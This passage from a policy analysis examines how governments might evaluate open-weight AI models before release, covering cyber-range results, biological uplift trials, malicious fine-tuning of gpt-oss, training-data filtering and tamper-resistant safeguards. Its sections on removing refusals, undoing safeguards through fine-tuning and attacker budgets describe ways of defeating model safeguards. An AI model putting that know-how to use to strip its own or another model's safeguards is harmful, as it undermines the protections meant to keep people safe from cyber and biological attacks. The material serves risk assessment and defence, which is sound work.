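AISI measures the lag by finding an older closed model that performs about as well as the open-weight model and counting the months between their release dates. CAISI compares trend lines fitted to the ratings of leading American and Chinese models. The choice of tests affects the measured lag at least as much as the method does. V4-Pro was five months behind on AISI's short tasks, more than seven behind on The Last Ones, and about eight behind on CAISI's overall rating. DeepSeek's own choice of benchmarks made it look about two months behind.

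CAISI's figure is more trustworthy than DeepSeek's because CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results and included some that aren't public. But it measures general ability, so AISI's two figures are more useful to an official interested in cyberattacks. It makes sense to quote both, since the range result is closer to a real attack and the task result is based on more data.

Earlier CAISI tests show open-weight models improving over a longer period. On CVE-Bench, a set of cyber tasks, DeepSeek's R1 from January 2025 scored 27%, its V3.1 from August scored 37%, and Kimi K2 Thinking from November scored 51%. GPT-5 scored 66%. But Kimi K2 Thinking did no better than V3.1 on a second cyber benchmark.

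When AISI published its estimate of 4 to 7 months in July, it warned that open-weight models might not repeat the unusually large jumps that closed models had made in the spring. K3.1 Pro has now reached that level on the new ranges. It launched about four and a half months after Mythos 5, and its weights became public about five months after Mythos 5. The date of the weight release is better for judging national security, because Moonshot could still have withdrawn the model before then.

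A lag in months is a poor measure of the difference in ability unless the pace of progress is also known. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated that the length of the cyber tasks models can complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that pace, a lag of 4 to 7 months means the best closed models can handle tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as the best open-weight models. Two closed models have since beaten the trend, so the same lag may now mean a larger difference in ability.

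GPT-6 Astra, announced in September 2026, can complete Zero Energy too. If open-weight models continue to lag closed ones by 4 to 7 months, one should be able to do so roughly between January and April 2027. This is consistent with the view of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which expects open-weight models to match today's best closed models during 2027. But the estimate of the lag comes from a handful of models, so one unusually good or bad release could change it.

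### Which networks the results apply to

After Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a cyber range, AISI concluded that the model could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable" company networks on its own once given access. AISI and CAISI drew the same conclusion about Kimi K3. The range was built with a route for the attacker to follow, it has no defensive software, and nothing happens if the model sets off an alert.

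The results for K3.1 Pro support a somewhat broader claim, because Doing Life has antivirus software and the other basic protections that many small companies lack. Both versions still contain planted weaknesses, and no one monitors them for attacks. Failure also has no consequences on a range, whereas a failed attack on a real company may alert it to the next one. That risk of detection protects a single closely monitored target better than it protects hospitals in general, since a gang can try each hospital once and move on.

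These results don't show whether an open-weight model can break into a well-defended network. Faisal reports AISI's view that neither K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 can compromise a well-secured network with no known weaknesses. Twelve failed attempts are fair evidence for this view, but they don't rule out a success rate of one in five, and an attacker might spend more on each attempt than AISI did.

Zero Energy brings the tests closer to conditions at a well-secured company. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), AISI reports that the two models found routes its staff had not put there. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. But even Zero Energy had no security team. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) write that assessments probably now need active defenders, because the simpler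 settings have become too easy for models. They acknowledge that such tests cost far more to build and that the results depend on how good the defenders are. A government could screen models on the cheap ranges and use defended ranges only for models that complete the cheap ones.

### Why the scores are probably too low

AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro, and says its results probably underestimate them slightly. It used the same general set-up for K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5, which makes the comparison fair, but an attacker who downloads K3.1 Pro can spend weeks adapting the tools and instructions to it.

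The limit on tokens also holds scores down. AISI's paper *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that performance on two ranges rose steadily each time testers multiplied the computing budget, with no sign of levelling off. Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens. Testers could run each model at several budgets and report how the score changes, so that officials can estimate how well an attacker with more money would do.

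Tests of unaided models also leave out what a human operator adds. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, commissioned by AISI, used a randomised trial with 157 participants to measure how much AI helps less skilled attackers. The trial ended in January 2026, before Mythos Preview or any open-weight model in the table above came out, so it can't show what a novice could do with K3.1 Pro.

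Because these errors mostly understate a model's ability, an official should treat a success as firm evidence of ability and a failure as provisional. If investigators began to find open-weight models carrying out real attacks that the same models had failed at on a range, that would mean testers were using too little effort or too few tokens. The ranges would be too easy if models that completed them kept failing against ordinary companies.

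## Testing whether a model helps make biological weapons

Testers can have a model attack a simulated company network, but they can't ask a volunteer to make a dangerous pathogen to see whether a model helps, so they use substitutes. The weakest are written questions about biology. Questions about failed experiments are closer to the real work, and exercises in which people write a plan are closer still. The strongest are trials in which beginners do harmless laboratory work with or without a model. So far these methods have given very different results.

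Making a biological weapon takes somebody in a laboratory, whereas a model can carry out a cyberattack by itself. The important measure for biological weapons is therefore uplift, which is how much better people do with the model than without it. Uplift depends on the people as well as the model.

### Questions on paper

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, describes two private tests, each with more than 280 open-ended questions. People with doctorates or similar experience scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. Models first beat the biologists in early 2024, and by late 2025 they scored up to 60% higher.

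Troubleshooting questions are a better substitute, because a beginner is likely to need help when an experiment fails. The best-known set is the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical virology but leaves out explicitly hazardous material. Götting and colleagues introduced it in 2025 and reported that OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%, while virologists averaged 22.1% on questions that matched their specialities. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives an expert score of 21.1% on the 107 questions that don't need images. A model can therefore beat the experts on this test and still get most answers wrong, and a novice may be less likely than an expert to notice the errors.

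By the end of 2025, every leading model UK AISI tested beat human experts at troubleshooting. The best model did almost 90% better than the experts, who scored 44% in biology. Models had also overtaken experts on questions that included photographs and were worded as a beginner might ask them.

Newer tests have models do some of the work. *ABC-Bench* (2026) sets tasks that combine biology with software, and the leading models match or exceed experts on it. In one real-world check, an OpenAI model wrote and ran instructions that a laboratory robot carried out successfully. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (November 2026) has 100 routine tasks. They use raw experimental data because the tidy images in scientific papers may leave out the ambiguity of ordinary laboratory work.

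Models do less well when they have to decide what to do next. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave models the records of real laboratories up to each of 20 decision points and compared their choices with the laboratories' own. The two best, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41% of the criteria. One-sentence hints showed that the models had the necessary knowledge, but a novice wouldn't know which hint to give.

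Written tests are most useful for identifying models that pose little risk. A model that can't answer basic questions about failed experiments is unlikely to help a novice overcome them. A high score is much weaker evidence that a model would help, and it no longer distinguishes the leading models because they all score high.

### Planning exercises

Two studies from early 2024 shaped the early debate. Mouton, Lucas and Guest at RAND had 36 people with different levels of experience plan a hypothetical biological attack, some with a model and some with only the internet. Experts found no significant difference in how workable the two groups' plans were. OpenAI ran a similar comparison with GPT-4, using 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. With the model, biologists scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy on a ten-point scale and students scored 0.25 points higher, but neither difference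 was statistically significant.

The RAND participants used public versions of the models, which sometimes refused to help. OpenAI gave its participants a research version with fewer restrictions. Only OpenAI's design makes sense for an open-weight model, because users can remove the refusals.

Later exercises found larger effects. Anthropic reported that, in a 2025 trial, people with doctorates scored 1.97 times as high on a written virology task with Claude Opus 4.5 as with the internet alone. A 2026 trial for its Mythos Preview model included 33 biologists with doctorates, who averaged 0.64 out of 1 with AI and 0.37 without. Graders still didn't judge even the best plans fully workable.

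UK AISI tested whether people with no scientific background could write a feasible plan for a virology experiment. The odds of success were 4.7 times as high for those who used leading models as for those who had only the internet. If 20% of the internet-only group had succeeded, 54% of the model group would have, a success rate 2.7 times as high.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) is the largest published comparison of this kind. Across eight sets of computer-based tasks, novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with the internet (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with models also outscored experts without models on three of the four sets that had expert scores.

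The critique *Novice Uplift?* puts the novices' accuracy at about 5% without models and 17% with them, so even assisted novices were usually wrong. It also objects that all but one of the task sets were too benign to reveal much about weapons. The second objection is more serious, but it applies to nearly every published test, because researchers avoid publishing tasks that would help an attacker.

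### Novices in the laboratory

The first public laboratory trials were very small. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reports a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory with ten employees who had never done laboratory work. They attempted a standard exercise with harmless bacteria. Some used a reasoning model, and the others had only the internet. The model seemed to help a little, but ten people are too few to be sure.

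The main evidence is a trial by the research group Active Site, described in full in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Active Site recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly gave 77 of them access to the leading models of mid-2025 as well as the internet. The other 76 had only the internet. For eight weeks, both groups worked in a fully equipped laboratory, without instructions or a teacher, on harmless tasks that resemble steps in making a virus. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests, and the staff who judged the results didn't know who had used a model.

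Four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed all three core tasks, a difference well within chance. The models looked more useful on individual tasks. In the one that involved keeping cells alive, 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. The group with models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

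When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that a model made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a moderate hindrance) to 2.62 (a substantial help). They did this analysis after seeing that few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they had planned.

The team had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to finish the core tasks, but fewer did. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect if the model doubled the odds of finishing, and a 73% chance if it tripled them. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* concludes that the result gives "some confidence there was not a large effect", which seems about right.

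UK AISI says that in its internal studies, novices succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and those who used the model more were more likely to succeed, but it published no figures. Hong and colleagues found no link between use and success in the task where they could check. Heavy users may also have succeeded more often for other reasons, such as trying harder.

### Why the results differ

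Low success rates and small groups can partly explain why a model that helps on a written test shows no clear benefit in the laboratory. Suppose a task has a planning stage and a hands-on stage. A novice gets the plan right 30% of the time without a model and 60% of the time with one. A novice with a correct plan then has a 15% chance of succeeding at the hands-on stage, with or without the model. A written test would show planning success rising from 30% to 60%. Success in the laboratory would also double, but only from 4.5% to 9%. In groups of 77, that means about three or four successes without the model and seven with it, a difference that often arises by chance.

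The hands-on stage also requires skills that are hard to learn from text. Participants in both groups of the Active Site trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, and 40% of those with access to models never uploaded a photograph of their work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that discusses the trial alongside Zhang's study, suggests that models may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work.

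Novices also get less out of a model than it can offer. In Zhang's study, models working alone often did better than novices using them. Written benchmarks don't measure this problem because experts write the questions, using the right vocabulary and including the relevant details.

The models frequently gave wrong advice about which materials to use, a choice that took no manual skill. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a SecureBio and RAND analysis from November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reviewed the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. In one core task, 60 people with models had requested materials, and the original coding counted 56 of them as having chosen correctly. By their last attempt, only 29 were using both the right materials and a suitable method. Twelve people succeeded, so the success rate at the hands-on stage could have been as high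 as 41% (12 of 29) instead of 21% (12 of 56).

This finding makes the trial less reassuring than many people thought. Participants struggled partly because of the models' mistakes, not only because they lacked manual skill, so better models could help them more. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions. Nobody has yet published a trial of similar size with the newer models, so their effect on lab work is unknown.

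An official setting a threshold can use a written test to decide which models need more scrutiny, as long as a high score isn't treated as proof of danger. A laboratory trial can support a decision to hold a model back, but a trial that finds no effect clears the model only if the trial was large enough to detect the effect that worries the official.

The official also has to say how large that effect is. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes a forecasting exercise linked to the Active Site trial. Participants thought that a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold uplift. This is an informed guess, and participants in the broader project had overestimated how many novices would finish. Still, it connects a trial result to the harm, which a benchmark score doesn't do.

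Time is a bigger obstacle to running more trials than cost. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, puts the cost of the Active Site trial at $1.9 million. Two leading written benchmarks cost about $0.4 million and $2.9 million. But the trial took four people more than a year, and nearly eight months passed between the first session and publication. Open-weight models usually catch up sooner than that, so they could match the tested models before the results were published. A government could shorten the delay by keeping a laboratory, a protocol and a list of volunteers ready, and by starting a trial when a capable closed model appears instead of waiting for its open-weight equivalent.

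### Open-weight models

Much less is known about open-weight models. OpenAI assessed gpt-oss-120b mainly through written tests of a version it had fine-tuned for biology. UK AISI and CAISI's assessment of Kimi K3 focused on cyber capabilities, so officials could not use it to make a decision about biological risk.

*Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026), a small independent study, covered dual-use knowledge, which has both peaceful and harmful uses. The audit ran K3 on Moonshot's own service with its filter active, and on another company's servers without the filter. This is a sensible comparison for an open-weight model, but the audit also turned off K3's reasoning in the second set-up, so comparing the two wouldn't isolate the filter's effect.

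RAND's *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) compared seven closed and open-weight models on choosing and running specialised biology software. Many scored around 80% on straightforward questions about which tool does what. All did worse when the question described a realistic project, and they were often inconsistent when they ran the software themselves.

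The closed models often refused the riskier requests, or their filters blocked them. If scoring counts a refusal as a failure, a closed model that refuses often looks less capable than an open-weight model that answers everything. *ABC-Bench* excludes refused questions from its analysis, which is better for measuring ability, though the remaining questions may be easier than the ones the model refused.

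Trials with novices also leave out trained people, who may benefit more. In September 2026, CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reported that Anthropic had blocked scientists whose use of Claude could support biological weapons development. A laboratory trial with undergraduates provides little evidence about such scientists, and the developer of an open-weight model couldn't have blocked them.

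### Models trained on biological sequences

Developers train biological design models on DNA or protein sequences to propose or analyse new ones. Lee and colleagues cite a count of more than 1,100 AI-enabled biological tools released since 2019. Many have sophisticated abilities, but using them has generally required expertise. This was one reason to treat them separately from chatbots, as the 2023 executive order did by setting a lower compute threshold for them.

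The separation between general models and biological design tools is breaking down. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* finds that general models can increasingly run some design work on their own, which makes the tools available to more people and lets experts try far more designs. Anyone who downloads an open-weight chat model can connect it to a design tool, so officials who test the model alone may underestimate what it can do. They should also test the two together.

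People disagree about how much the design models can do by themselves. In 2025, King and colleagues used a model trained on genetic sequences to design working bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria and not people. *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?* (eukaryote, 2026) compares this to a language model producing a variation on a famous poem after studying many copies of it. On this view, the model knew one family of viruses well but was far from inventing a new kind. The author still wants such work to stop because these limits may not last.

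In a similar example from chemistry, *AIが生物兵器を生む日*, in MIT Technology Review's Japanese edition, reports that a drug-discovery model run in reverse generated 40,000 toxic molecules in six hours. A list of molecules is still far from a weapon, because someone would have to make and use them. An uplift study would have to test whether the model also helps with those later stages. The large novice trials so far have been about biology, so the evidence on chemical weapons is thinner.

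### Who has to prove what

With evidence this uncertain, the decision to release a model depends largely on whether the default is to withhold it until someone shows that it is safe enough, or to allow its release unless someone shows that it provides real uplift.

*Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) argues that models can already guide motivated users towards a weapon. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak) warns against relying on attackers' lack of laboratory experience, because the simplest route to misuse needs only foundational skills. Both arguments support the first rule. Leading developers have acted on a version of it for closed models. In May 2025, Anthropic applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached the company's biological threshold,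 although it hadn't established this.

Supporters of waiting can point out that nobody has yet measured a large effect in laboratory work. MIT Technology Review notes that quite a few scientists consider current measures sufficient, and *Novice Uplift?* argues that carrying out an attack remains difficult and that attackers have easier methods. The first rule may also be impossible to satisfy. Even if none of the 77 people with models had finished the core tasks, the true success rate could still have been nearly 4%. If "safe" means no detectable possibility of harm, no affordable trial could show that a capable model is safe.

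The disagreement is easier to handle once both sides name a level of uplift. If the official's limit is a fivefold increase in success on a typical task, both rules would allow the release of a model like those in the Active Site trial, because the trial's plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, all below five. If the limit is a twofold increase, the rules conflict. The first would hold the model back because the top of the range is above two, and the second would release it because the bottom is below two. A larger trial would narrow the range and might lead both rules to the same decision.

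The two rules would have led to quite different decisions about recent models if their developers had wanted to publish the weights. The table assumes that officials applied the rules without a stated limit, which is roughly how people argue about them now.

| Model | Main evidence | Hold back until shown safe | Release until uplift is shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, early 2024 | Small, non-significant gains in planning | Probably release, since models still trailed experts at troubleshooting | Release |
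| Leading closed models, mid-2025 | Above experts on paper; no significant effect on the core laboratory tasks | Hold back | Release |
| gpt-oss-120b, August 2025 | Below OpenAI's High level after hostile fine-tuning | Release only if written tests are enough | Release |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Clear gains for biologists writing plans | Hold back | Depends on whether better plans count as uplift |
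| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Government assessment focused on cyber | Hold back until someone tests it | Release |

The main weakness of the second rule, as Kimi K3 shows, is that a model passes automatically if nobody has tested whether it helps people make biological weapons. This gives developers another reason not to test. Under the first rule, a government that is slow to test could block a harmless model indefinitely.

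For open-weight models, the first rule is the better starting point if it has a stated limit and a deadline. A model that does poorly on troubleshooting questions could be released immediately. One that does well would first be tested in a planning exercise and, if that also showed large gains, in a laboratory trial using either the same model or a closed one of similar ability. If the government hadn't produced a result by the deadline, the developer could publish the weights. The limit should probably be well below fivefold, because Hong and colleagues caution that their trial does not estimate the worst case, and published weights will remain in use while the tools around them improve.

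If repeated trials found no meaningful effect from models that the planning exercises had flagged, officials would know that the exercises were too sensitive. It would be harder to tell if the exercises were not sensitive enough, because attacks are so rare that years could pass without one even if the risk had risen substantially. Officials would therefore have to watch for earlier signs, such as novices finishing the core tasks much more often in each new trial.

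## Testing the model as attackers could change it

Testing an open-weight model only as released can miss much of what it can do. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe a test of open-ended questions about making a biological threat, on which experts score about 20%. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored zero as released because it refused to answer, but it outscored the experts after OpenAI trained it further.

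People who download a model can remove its refusals, train it in a new skill, or connect it to tools such as a web browser. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel) reports that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without refusals have appeared since its release, so attackers often won't have to remove the refusals themselves. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites research in which users accidentally weakened a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it for harmless purposes, often without standard tests detecting the change.

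### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

Developers of earlier open-weight models mostly reported how often their models refused unsafe requests. Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI instead trained the larger of the two models to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, which Wallace and colleagues call malicious fine-tuning. They left out AI self-improvement, the third area OpenAI tracks, because the model was far below the company's High level in that area and a little more training was unlikely to bring it to that level.

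OpenAI imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training software, the ability to collect specialised data and a computing budget of at least $1 million. This attacker could improve gpt-oss substantially but couldn't build a similar model from scratch. OpenAI used its own training system, which is probably better than what most attackers have.

For biology, the team trained the model on specialist datasets and taught it to use a web browser better. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 hacking challenges and kept the professional-level ones for the final test. They compared the results with those of o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below High in both areas. The biology comparison also included three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

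| Test | gpt-oss after hostile training, compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical know-how about biological threats | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding mistakes in laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Open-ended questions about biological threats | Worse | No clear difference |
| Troubleshooting protocols that aren't online | Worse | Clearly better than all three |
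| Four outside biology tests | About the same | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Professional hacking challenges | Worse | Not compared |
| Five simulated networks | Neither solved any without hints | Not compared |

Most of the improvement in biology came from removing the model's refusals and giving it a browser, with less from specialist training. If the same holds for other models, a government with a small testing budget could measure most of a model's worst-case capability in biology by testing a version that doesn't refuse and can search the web, without paying for a long training run.

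In cybersecurity, hostile training made little difference. The released model never refused the hacking tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and browsing helped it make progress only 4% of the time. It mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or giving up on a promising approach too early. Newer models are much better at long tasks, so this result is a poor guide to how hostile training would affect them.

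Wallace and colleagues also estimated that an attacker would need 367 tries at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. Someone searching public code for flaws could make that many attempts, but on a live network they would probably attract attention.

### Outside review and limits

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran the four outside tests with OpenAI. Its results were slightly less reassuring than OpenAI's own, because the altered model roughly matched o3 instead of falling behind it. SecureBio finished before Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out, so its comparison omits the two newest open-weight models. METR also gave feedback on the study. But OpenAI itself decided to release the model, and Özcan and colleagues object that it did so under its own framework and without external oversight.

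The study may understate what an attacker could achieve. It used fairly little training data and basic tools, and its hacking data included no previously unknown flaws in real software. Wallace and colleagues also didn't try restoring the hazardous biology material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data, and they acknowledge that an attacker who did so might gain more than they did.

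The comparison with other open-weight models has a different bias. The team didn't give those models the same hostile training, so gpt-oss probably looks more dangerous relative to them than it was. This error makes a release decision more cautious. It would matter more if an official later used the same figures to judge one of the other models.

### Whether other developers have repeated it

At least one developer, Thinking Machines Lab, has tested its model as attackers could change it. Before releasing the weights of Inkling in July 2026, the company ran "a fine-tuning study to elicit worst-case capabilities", according to its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026). NVIDIA, which also offers the model, mentions tests of versions with suppressed refusals. Four outside organisations had early access, and one, FAR.AI, looked for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and in chemical, biological,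 radiological and nuclear weapons. Thinking Machines concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models.

Not every developer reports such tests. According to Özcan and colleagues, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks of gpt-oss and presented no comparable evaluations. The companies may have run such tests privately, but an official has no way of knowing.

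### Keeping dangerous material out of training

The main alternative to testing for the worst case is to make the worst case less harmful. If a model never learned how pathogens spread, an attacker who removes its refusals still has to teach it the subject.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters and on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one on unfiltered text and the others on text from which they had removed documents about biology that could be misused. Software searched each document for words such as "pathogen", and about 8% of the documents in the main training set contained at least two of the listed terms. The strictest filter removed all of these documents. A milder one passed some of them to a second program, which judged whether each was really about the dangerous topics.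 Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used in training.

O'Brien and colleagues tested the models with harmless questions whose answers indicate knowledge relevant to biological threats. In the original multiple-choice set, always picking the longest of the four answers got 46% right, while guessing should get 25%. They therefore dropped the questions that models could answer from the options alone, and added a format in which the model couldn't compare the options. In that format the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering didn't lower their scores on general knowledge and reasoning.

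The team then fine-tuned the models, as an attacker could, on the kind of text the filter had removed. The filtered models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much fine-tuning as safeguards added after training had withstood. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia articles didn't bring the knowledge back.

Filtering proved weak when the team supplied the missing information during use. They wrote 1,000 questions about biology papers and gave the models the relevant abstract with each one. The filtered models answered these well because they could get the facts they lacked from the abstract. Someone could similarly connect a filtered model to a search engine or a folder of papers. Browsing was also one of the two main sources of gpt-oss's gains in biology, so filtering is weakest against a change that is known to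 improve a model's performance in that field.

O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person with the search tool could read the papers without the model's help, so the model would add little. This is probably right for simple facts, but it is less convincing for a novice who can't tell which paper matters or what it means. Novices in Zhang's trial did much better with models than with the internet alone, although those models still had their biology knowledge.

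The result also may not apply to much larger models. Even the unfiltered model in *Deep Ignorance* answered only about half of the original questions correctly, and a much larger one might work out some missing facts from the ordinary biology it had kept. The gpt-oss study reports that OpenAI roughly halved the text from several biology datasets, yet gpt-oss did as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model with similar general ability trained without this reduction. This is only a small warning, because halving the text is far milder than removing it, and a model can learn the same facts from the half that remains.

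### Filtering hacking skills out of Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot tried filtering in a different field, cybersecurity, when it released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) gives the fullest account. Moonshot noticed the model getting better at exploiting software flaws as training continued, and traced the skill to security material in the general training data and security tasks in the model's practice exercises. Moonshot removed both from the version it meant to publish but kept the general programming tasks.

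Moonshot then compared the two versions on an unpublished in-house test. The model gets a short hint and the source code of real software, such as the Linux kernel, that has a recently disclosed flaw. It has three attempts to take control of the program with the usual defences switched on. The unfiltered version succeeded on 90.5% of the tasks and the released version on 81%. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also reports that the earlier Kimi K3 succeeded on 33.3%.

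The unfiltered model therefore scored 57.2 points higher than K3, and filtering removed 9.5 of those points, or about a sixth of the improvement. The released model fails twice as often as the unfiltered one, but it still succeeds four times in five, compared with nine times in ten, so a criminal using it is barely worse off. The criminal could also switch to DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash, which scored 85.7% by Moonshot's own count.

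The likely reason is that exploiting a flaw is largely ordinary programming. A model has to read unfamiliar code, work out why it fails, write a small program, run it and fix what went wrong. Programmers use the same skills to repair bugs, so a developer that removed all the training for them would have a model of little use for programming. In biology, some of the dangerous knowledge is in specialised papers, which a developer can filter out of the training data without much harm to the model's other abilities. Filtering is therefore more promising against biological weapons than against cyberattacks, although laboratory troubleshooting may overlap with harmless biology in much the same way.

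Maier concludes that nobody had trained the model to hack on purpose. That is generous, since its exercises included security tasks, but the score of 81% without them suggests that much of the skill would have appeared anyway. Outsiders can't check these figures because the test is private. The independent evidence of the skill that remained is that the model matched Claude Mythos 5 on AISI's new ranges. That result is not a worst case, because AISI ran the model unmodified.

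Still, the comparison is more than most developers provide. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading companies had mentioned filtering their training data, but none had given precise details of what or how much they removed, or how they checked that the filtering worked. Maier suggests asking other developers for the same figures with and without filtering, and an official should do so whenever a developer cites filtering as a reason to approve a release. The score without filtering also roughly indicates what an attacker could restore by retraining the model, though an attacker with better data than Moonshot's might exceed it.

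### Safeguards meant to resist tampering

Researchers have also tried to build safeguards into a finished model so that fine-tuning can't easily remove them. The evidence up to August 2025 is discouraging. O'Brien and colleagues reviewed earlier work and found that attackers could consistently undo these safeguards within several hundred training steps, and often far fewer. They left one well-known method out of their own experiments because it took a lot of compute and was delicate. Other teams had found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly and made the model's writing less fluent.

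Circuit breaking, which disrupts the model's internal processing when a harmful topic comes up, had been the most tamper-resistant method in an earlier comparison. In the newer tests, it suppressed dangerous biology knowledge about as well as filtering, as long as nobody changed the weights. It also stopped the model from using dangerous information in a document the user supplied, which filtering couldn't do. But fine-tuning on Wikipedia, which involved no harmful material, quickly made it ineffective. A company that fine-tuned such a model on its own documents could remove the safeguard without meaning to.

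Circuit breaking and filtering together resisted a wider range of attacks than either one alone. No combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the relevant documents. The team also trained models on false biology, hoping that false information would be harder to correct than missing information would be to supply. This gave no clear benefit over filtering and often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because the false documents taught them the vocabulary.

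Özcan and colleagues think it is far too early to dismiss tamper-resistant safeguards and want more investment in them. That is a reasonable research policy, but an official deciding on a release this month should treat such a safeguard as raising an attacker's costs and ask by how much. An increase from $50 to $500 would protect hospitals from very few attackers.

### Setting the attacker's budget

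How dangerous a model looks in a worst-case test depends on how much the tester can spend. Each fine-tuning attack in *Deep Ignorance* ran for about 17 hours on two chips, or 34 chip-hours, which would cost about $85 if a chip rents for $2.50 an hour. At the same price, the $1 million in the gpt-oss study would buy 400,000 chip-hours. The filtered models therefore resisted an attacker with very little money, but the experiment doesn't show how they would fare against the attacker OpenAI imagined.

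Larger models cost more to alter, but often less than people might expect. By the formula used earlier for training compute, fine-tuning Kimi K3 on 305 million tokens, the amount used in *Deep Ignorance*, would take:

6 × (104 × 10^9) × (305 × 10^6) ≈ 1.9 × 10^20 operations

One A100 chip performs about that many in a week. But K3 is too big for one chip's memory, so the attacker would need many chips at once, and they would work less efficiently. Training by trial and error also costs more, because the model has to generate all its attempts. Even so, a successful ransomware gang could probably afford to make modest changes to a very large model.

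Data can be a tighter limit. Wallace and colleagues note that assembling some of their biology datasets took more expertise than a novice would probably have, so their result is closer to an upper bound on what novices could do. A foreign intelligence service, by contrast, may have a private collection of software flaws that OpenAI's training data lacked, so a test using only public data would understate what it could do.

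Expertise is the hardest of the three to specify, because attackers can hire it. For the five-person gang in the hospital example, an official might allow the testers $20,000, any public data and two months' work by a competent freelancer. The testers would use these resources to alter the model, then run it on the 40 hospital flaws. Suppose the unaltered version exploits 2 flaws, the altered version exploits 5, and the open-weight threshold is 4. The official should then hold the model back, even though testing only the unaltered version would have led to approval.

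But the gang's own budget isn't always the right limit. If somebody richer trains a better hacking model and publishes it, the gang can download it for free. People already publish versions without refusals. They may be slower to publish one that cost them $1 million, since they could sell access instead, but a single generous or careless owner would be enough. It makes sense to test with two budgets, one for what the named attacker can do alone and a much larger one for what somebody else might do and give away. A model that fails only with the larger budget is a less urgent danger, so the official can give that result less weight.

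Testers also need enough access to retrain the model. A hosted service, like the one AISI and CAISI used for Kimi K3, usually only lets them ask it questions. A worst-case test before release requires either the weights or a developer willing to do the training under supervision. Supervised training is likely to be quicker because the developer already has the staff and software, but it brings back the developer's incentive to test badly. Officials could reduce that problem by fixing the budget in advance, asking for records of how the developer spent it, and keeping the final test questions secret.

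### How long a pass lasts

Wallace and colleagues tested gpt-oss with the methods available in mid-2025, and training methods, tools and public datasets have kept improving since. A pass therefore means only that an attacker with a given budget couldn't make the model dangerous at the time of the test.

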